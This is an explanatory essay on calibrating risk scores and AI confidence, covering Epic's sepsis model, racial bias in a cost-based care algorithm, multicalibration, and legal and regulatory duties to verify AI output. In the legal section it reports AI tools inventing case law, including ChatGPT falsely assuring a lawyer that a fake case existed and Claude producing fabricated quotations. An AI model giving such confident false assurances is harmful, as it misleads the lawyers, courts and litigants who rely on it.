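Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, and the company described its output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

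*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and the scores were poorly calibrated.

| Highest score | Hospitalizations | With sepsis | Share with sepsis |
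|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more (alert) | 6,971 | 843 | 12% |
| Below 6 | 31,484 | 1,709 | 5.4% |

Sepsis occurred in 7% of all patients and in only 12% of those the model flagged, and the model missed two-thirds of the cases. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it correctly flagged, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one who might have been treated sooner because of an alert.

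Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that their threshold was low. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it makes the model miss even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

Different definitions of sepsis help explain why the Michigan study found Epic's tool less accurate than claimed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan study also used clinical signs and their timing.

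Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers later used only data from before any tests or treatment. A score like this can look accurate in old records but be of little use as a warning.

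### The same score in other hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a score was tested and the cases it is now used on. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Even a sample that large doesn't help if the next hospital's patients are different from those in it.

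*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. The data include one study of nine hospitals, with about 800,000 encounters, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of encounters) and highest at two where the rate was below 5%. The model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Such patients probably have abnormal test results for many reasons besides sepsis.

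The score doesn't show any of this. The software applies the same formula everywhere, so a 6 looks the same whether 5% or 20% of the patients who get it have sepsis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could send its COVID-19 cases to staff because it knew what had changed, but a hospital usually has to compare scores with outcomes to discover that anything has changed.

The simplest kind of shift is a change in how common the condition is. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a different sepsis model, built from 157 patients of whom 33.8% had sepsis. Among emergency patients with a suspected infection, the real share is 5% to 15%. Suppose such a model is calibrated on its own sample and gives a patient a 60% chance, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. For a department where 10% have sepsis, the odds have to be multiplied by

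(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.338 / 0.662) = 0.218

That makes the odds 0.33 to 1, or a 25% chance. This correction requires just the local sepsis rate, but it works only if patients with sepsis look the same in both places, and so do patients without it. If the new hospital's doctors order antibiotics earlier, for example, the formula no longer holds.

### Recalibrating on local patients

The more general remedy is local recalibration, in which the hospital uses the known outcomes of its own recent patients to fit a correction such as Platt scaling. The outcomes have to be recent because last year's data doesn't reflect what changed this year. The hospital also needs many of them. If about 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, it needs about 1,000 flagged patients to estimate that share to within two percentage points.

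Recalibration can't improve a poor ranking, so at the hospital with an AUROC of 0.54, a recalibrated model would give nearly every patient a probability close to the average. The hospital could at least tell from this that it shouldn't rely on the model.

The labels can also be biased. The usual research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out cases that nobody treated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the model's prediction then counts as correct partly because of the alert itself. A hospital can avoid the second problem by first running the model without showing staff the scores.

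### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, replaced the old definition of sepsis with an international consensus definition. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients, which goes further than recalibration because it can change how the model ranks them.

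In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own records. Because the best threshold differs between systems, they compared the systems at whatever score would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
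|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, even though both sites had tuned the model locally. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, since the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version, and 95 were using the new one.

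The new version ranked patients by risk better than the old one, but its score still wasn't a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained it on about 250,000 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group and then ran it silently on 198,494 more. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no threshold produced a group in which more than half the patients had sepsis. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05, but only 2.9% of patients had sepsis, so the typical error in the probability was larger than the average risk. The same ECE would be excellent for a language model answering trivia questions.

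They also applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. One set of scores can't be calibrated for all three, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can check their calibration.

The most recent evaluation is less favorable. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, with six false alerts for each true one. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when it was judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUROC of 0.62 may slightly understate the model's performance, though,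 because it averages separate results for each hour of the stay and so doesn't reflect that the model gave higher scores in the first hours, when most of the sepsis occurred.

### A score calibrated for cost

The second algorithm passed the calibration test that the sepsis model failed. Health systems use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, while doctors decided whether to admit their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

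The researchers asked whether, at any given score R, the average outcome Y was the same for both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the next year, and its scores were roughly calibrated for costs but not for health. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrollment begins, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than white patients with the same score.

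Both results follow from how much care people receive. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is due to barriers such as transport and time off work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but that didn't prevent the problem.

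Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until both groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share to 46.5%. That simulation used each patient's actual health during the year, which no algorithm knows in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained new algorithms on the same kind of data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

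Changing the target from cost to health made the algorithm only slightly worse at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk patients chosen by the cost algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the health algorithm. A health system that mainly wants to find expensive patients might reasonably prefer the cost algorithm, but it was a mistake to use its score to judge who was sickest.

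Human review corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Auditors would also have missed the problem, however large their sample, if they had compared the scores with patients' bills instead of their health.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. (PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* puts the reduction at 84%.)

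### Right on average and wrong for each group

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by splitting patients into groups, and grouping cases can also expose errors in a score that has the right target. Suppose a model sorts 3,000 letters from the public and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90.

| Letters | Number | Wrong | Share right | Gap from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 60 | 97% | 7 points too low |
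| Spanish | 1,000 | 240 | 76% | 14 points too high |
| All | 3,000 | 300 | 90% | none |

The model's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated overall but wrong for each of the two groups. If a check costs $5 and a missed error costs $40, a check is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is below 0.875. No score is that low, so staff accept everything, and four-fifths of the errors fall on the third of people who wrote in Spanish.

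The overall figure also depends on the mix of languages. If half of next year's letters are in Spanish, accuracy drops to 86.5% even though the model handles each language as well as before. A model that is calibrated for each language stays calibrated when the mix changes.

Language models have similar gaps. The temperature that suited Qwen on medical questions was 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic. When a question has two options whose raw scores differ by 20, the English temperature gives a confidence of 91% and the Arabic one gives 86%. A hospital that fitted its correction only on English questions would therefore show Arabic speakers a confidence about five percentage points too high in such a case. Question format also matters, as Claude Sonnet 5's overconfidence on questions with images showed.

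Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave a general form of the remedy in *Multicalibration*. The institution lists the groups it cares about, which may overlap, such as Spanish letters, handwritten letters and handwritten Spanish letters. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group g on the list and every confidence p,

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) ≈ p

with an allowance for combinations that hold very few cases. Their algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the gap is too large, moves those figures to the observed share, and repeats until no large gap is left. Each correction lowers the Brier score, so the process has to end.

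The algorithm would change the confidence for the letters from 0.90 to 0.97 for English and 0.76 for Spanish. The Brier score would fall from 0.090 to 0.080, and the AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.76. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this correction improves discrimination, because it uses each letter's language, which the original confidence did not reflect.

The method needs many marked cases in which the group is recorded. Measuring a share near 90% to within three points takes about 380 cases for each group at each confidence level. A group that makes up 1% of the letters would contribute only 100 cases to a random sample of 10,000, so the institution would have to sample it more heavily. Adding more groups takes little extra marking unless they are small, since one marked letter can count toward several groups. Some institutions don't record race or language, so they can't check calibration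 for groups defined by either.

### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Someone might also want a score to make the same errors in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this generally conflicts with calibration within groups. Suppose a share b of a group has an illness. Let y be the average score of its ill members and x the average score of the others. If the score is calibrated within the group, its overall average must equal b:

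by + (1 − b)x = b, so x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If two groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so b must be too. When one group is ill more often, a calibrated score must therefore have different averages in the two groups for ill members, healthy members, or both. The only exception is a perfect score, with x at 0 and y at 1.

Much the same arithmetic affects error rates at a threshold. Tuttle and colleagues applied a single threshold score of 25 to patients of all ages.

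| Age | Sepsis rate | Cases missed | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 65% | 1% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 41% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

The score missed most of the young patients with sepsis and raised a false alarm for a third of the old patients without it. A hospital could equalize the false-alarm rates by raising the threshold for old patients, but it would then miss more sepsis cases among them. It might also fail to send a nurse to an old patient when it would send one to a young patient at the same risk.

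An institution that only wants to minimize its losses should calibrate within groups and apply the same threshold to everyone, as long as errors do equal harm and checks take equal work in each group. The groups' error rates will then differ. Staff would check every Spanish letter and no English ones, so people who wrote in Spanish would wait longer for a reply. If staff caught every mistake in the letters they checked, the 60 remaining errors would all be in English letters.

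## The duty to check in courts and regulated professions

An institution may have a legal duty to check an output even if it calculates that checking would cost more than it saves. Courts in the United States and England expect lawyers to verify the authorities they cite, regardless of the model's confidence. Rules for other legal work, for high-risk AI in the European Union and for bank models mostly let the amount of review vary with the risk, but they don't include calibration as a reason to review less.

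### Invented citations in New York and London

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for helpful cases and cited what it produced, including six decisions that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz had looked for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, failed to find it and did not disclose this. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. It answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available on two legal databases.

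Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who files a brief certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that the rule requires lawyers to ensure that their filings are accurate. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court, so the penalty was for more than failing to check. He wrote that the record would look quite different if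 they had owned up promptly.

In England and Wales, the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) set out the duty more explicitly. A barrister had cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, whose citation number belongs to an unrelated dispute. The court warned that AI tools "may make confident assertions that are simply untrue". It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work.

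The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has compiled a database of such cases since 2023. It held 1,600 examples from 35 countries in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) and more than 2,000 by late October (Ott, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). In a narrower search of published judgments, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

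These counts can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't try to track all use of AI in court. The counts also leave out unnoticed invented citations, the same verification bias as with the unread records. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more carefully.

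### Why a confidence figure would not have been enough

Nobody had tested the accuracy of assurances like the one ChatGPT gave that *Varghese* was real. A calibrated probability would have been better evidence, but invented cases could still have reached the court. If a calibrated model gives each of the 20 citations in a brief a 99% chance of being real, and the errors are independent, about 18% of such briefs will contain at least one invented case. A judge who receives one of those briefs isn't helped by the accuracy of the others.

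The confidence figure may also reflect whether a source exists rather than whether the model has described it accurately. The barrister in *Ayinde* wrote that housing law "requires" a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a decision, but the statute provides only that it "may" do so. The statute is real, so a model could correctly report high confidence that it exists and still misstate it. Sugar (2026) observes in *A Spoonful Of Sugar* that modern tools often invent quotations from real cases or slightly distort what a court decided, and that these errors are harder to catch than a fictitious case name. A lawyer can find them only by reading the source.

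Asking an AI to do the checking has also failed. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000. According to Sugar, a man representing himself in Connecticut consulted four AI platforms and still filed four fabricated citations.

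Software can also check a citation against a database of judgments reliably and for almost nothing, so even an institution that only wanted to minimize costs would seldom skip this step. Lawyers can then spend their time reading what the cases decided, and confidence figures could still help them choose which to read first.

Confidence figures might also affect how a lawyer is punished for filing false material. In England, a lawyer is in contempt of court only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence isn't enough. A lawyer who relied on a well-tested confidence figure of 99% would probably escape a finding of contempt, but could still have to pay the other side's wasted costs and face the profession's regulator. One who saw a figure of 40% and filed anyway would be worse off than one who saw no figure.

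Neither judgment deals directly with a tool of proven accuracy. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before, so he couldn't cite its record as part of a "reasonable inquiry". The High Court of Justice was discussing freely available chatbots, which it considered incapable of reliable legal research. A lawyer with a better tool could try to distinguish both cases. But LoDuca's 25 years' experience of his colleague's work, a longer record than any language model has, didn't excuse him from asking about the research.

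### The American Bar Association's sliding scale

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is more flexible. The Association is a voluntary body, so its opinions aren't binding, but they influence lawyers' duties because most states have adopted its model rules in some form. Under the opinion, the right amount of verification will "depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task". A tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it provides "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

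The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract in the full set. Of the rules here, this comes closest to accepting a sample in place of individual checks. It doesn't mention calibration or specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

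A lawyer who checks AI summaries of 20 randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the summaries are wrong. The lawyer's experience is even weaker evidence if they have checked only the summaries that looked doubtful.

A tool marketed for legal work is not necessarily reliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. Current tools may do much better, but a lawyer would need evidence about the version they use.

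Opinion 512 requires lawyers to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before filing a document in court. Later rules have reinforced this requirement. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules requiring filings to verify that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". By August 2026 there were 797 court orders about AI use in filings, according to Sugar. Verifying citations is a single task for which the opinion already expected a full check, so requiring it doesn't reject the sliding scale for contract summaries or first drafts.

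The High Court of Justice quotes English guidance for judges, which advises that AI is a poor way to find new information the user can't verify independently, but may be useful as a reminder of material the user would recognize as correct.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Three of its articles concern checking.

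Article 13 requires the provider of a system to give the deployer, the institution that uses it, instructions that state the system's expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

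Neither article mentions confidence scores, calibration or the sampling of outputs. A provider could therefore declare an overall accuracy of 95% without giving the deployer any way to tell which outputs are wrong. The requirement on specific groups is more useful, because it could reveal a problem like the one with the Spanish letters in the previous section.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. They generally don't have to review every output, so a deployer could combine a review threshold with random audits. But software that accepted outputs with nobody able to intervene would be hard to reconcile with the article.

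For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This applies even to a 99.9% match from a well-calibrated system. The exception is where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for the police or for border, migration or asylum authorities.

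As passed in 2024, the Act applied these articles to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covered from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A deployer should confirm which date now applies to its system.

### Model risk in American banks

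US bank regulators have tied scrutiny to risk since at least 2011. In guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) warned of losses from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people. The Federal Reserve explained in its cover letter that banks where models had less impact might not need as complex an approach.

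The 2011 guidance also described back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with later outcomes, generally using expected ranges or statistical confidence intervals. If a model's 95% ranges contain the outcome only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident. Back-testing therefore tests the calibration of forecasts of quantities, not of a model's confidence in its answers.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still ties oversight to risk. Models that have a large effect on the business or serve an important purpose warrant rigorous oversight. A bank may only need to list its least important models and monitor their performance and importance.

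The new guidance mentions testing on data that the developers didn't use, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and "recalibration" when performance declines, which can mean refitting any part of a model. It doesn't discuss confidence scores or random audits of outputs, and it doesn't call for a person to review each output. The bank must establish that the model as a whole can be trusted, and it decides how much checking of individual outputs to add.

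However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that sorts loan applications with an ordinary statistical classifier has about 12 pages of advice on validating it, but a bank that reads them with a language model, like those in Ahuja's test of financial paperwork, must rely on its general risk management. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks that don't follow it will not face supervisory criticism, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

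### Reviewing in proportion to risk or reviewing each decision

The case for proportionate review is that institutions already trust experts whose reasoning they can't inspect. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, give the example of a surgeon. A hospital doesn't need a theory of the surgeon's mind. It needs evidence of competence in a defined role, records of how patients fare, someone who is liable for mistakes, and a way to withdraw permission to operate. They argue for authorizing each use of an AI system on similar terms. (They call this "calibrated verification", but they mean a system of governance, not statistical calibration.)

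Courts accept something similar when there are many documents to review. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), heard in the same New York district as Mata's later case, a magistrate judge approved software that predicts which of millions of emails are relevant to a lawsuit, with sampling to test its results. Reading every email would have cost far more, and people miss relevant documents too. The High Court of Justice also mentions large disclosure exercises as a legitimate use of AI, in the same judgment that requires lawyers to check their research.

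Institutions often lack the evidence that proportionate review depends on. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a forward-looking study of performance after release. Without such a study, a hospital that checks a device's output less because the device performed well before approval is assuming that it will perform as well in use, an assumption that failed with Epic's first sepsis model.

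The case for individual review starts with the person affected. Someone refused a loan or held on a mistaken match can reasonably ask who decided and why, and being told that 99% of these decisions are right doesn't explain their own. A named reviewer can give reasons and correct the mistake. Some documents are also valuable because they come from a particular person. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A more accurate tool would not have made it acceptable, because a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account.

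A signature doesn't guarantee that the signer reviewed the work. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury, but he had checked the brief mainly for style. If a clerk must approve 500 decisions a day, requiring a signature identifies someone to blame but probably leads to few corrections. Fewer but more careful checks, plus a random audit, could better protect the people affected.

Konrad and colleagues list six conditions for using an AI system, including monitoring, a named party who is accountable and a way for affected people to appeal. Strength in the other conditions can't make up for a missing one. Under these conditions, an institution could review only some outputs, provided that someone answers for the threshold and the audits, and that anyone affected can have a person review their case. This seems reasonable for injury codes or invoices, where most errors are small and reversible.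 It is less convincing for a court filing, since the judge and the other side have to rely on it immediately, or for a decision to detain someone, which an appeal can't undo.

### Who pays for an unchecked error

The person who skips a check often bears only part of the resulting loss. In Mata's case, Castel listed the harms to others: the opponent spends time and money exposing the invented cases, the court neglects other work, the client may lose arguments that real cases would have supported, and judges' reputations may suffer from invented opinions attributed to them. Sanctions shift some of this loss back to the lawyer, who then has more to lose from an error.

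Suppose checking a citation takes five minutes, costs $25 (at $300 an hour), and always catches an invented case. The next table shows the review threshold for several losses. The last loss is a hypothetical figure for a fine, the opponent's costs, and damage to the lawyer's practice.

| Lawyer's loss from an invented citation | Review threshold |
|---|---|
| $1,000 (the fine in Louisiana) | 0.975 |
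| $5,000 (the penalty in Mata's case) | 0.995 |
| $50,000 | 0.9995 |

These figures assume that every invented citation is noticed. If only one in ten were, the expected loss from a $5,000 fine would be $500, and the threshold would fall to 0.95. A lawyer who cared only about fines could then save money by leaving many citations unchecked. Besides imposing larger fines, courts have referred lawyers to their regulators. Sugar reports that in August 2026 a Connecticut judge imposed a $3,500 sanction on a lawyer and referred the case to the state bar, which can take away a license. When a lawyer files false citations, the High Court of Justice expects to refer the lawyer to their regulator in most cases, and considers public criticism alone enough only in unusual circumstances.

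Banks and other companies may expect insurance to cover part of their losses, but standard policies left significant gaps, according to a report cited by American Banker (2026). The same report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though probably from a very small number of cases. An institution should read its policy before setting its threshold on the assumption that an insurer will pay, because if the policy excludes AI, it would have to count the whole loss in its own calculation.

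Unchecked AI errors sometimes harm people who had no chance to catch them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court vacated an injunction against Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools and removed the judge from the case. A law clerk had used generative AI on an earlier order in the case, and that order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. The judge called the errors clerical. The appeals court also thought the judge had misapplied the law, so it might have vacated the injunction anyway. But the challengers lost a ruling in their favor partly because the judge's office had failed to check a draft.
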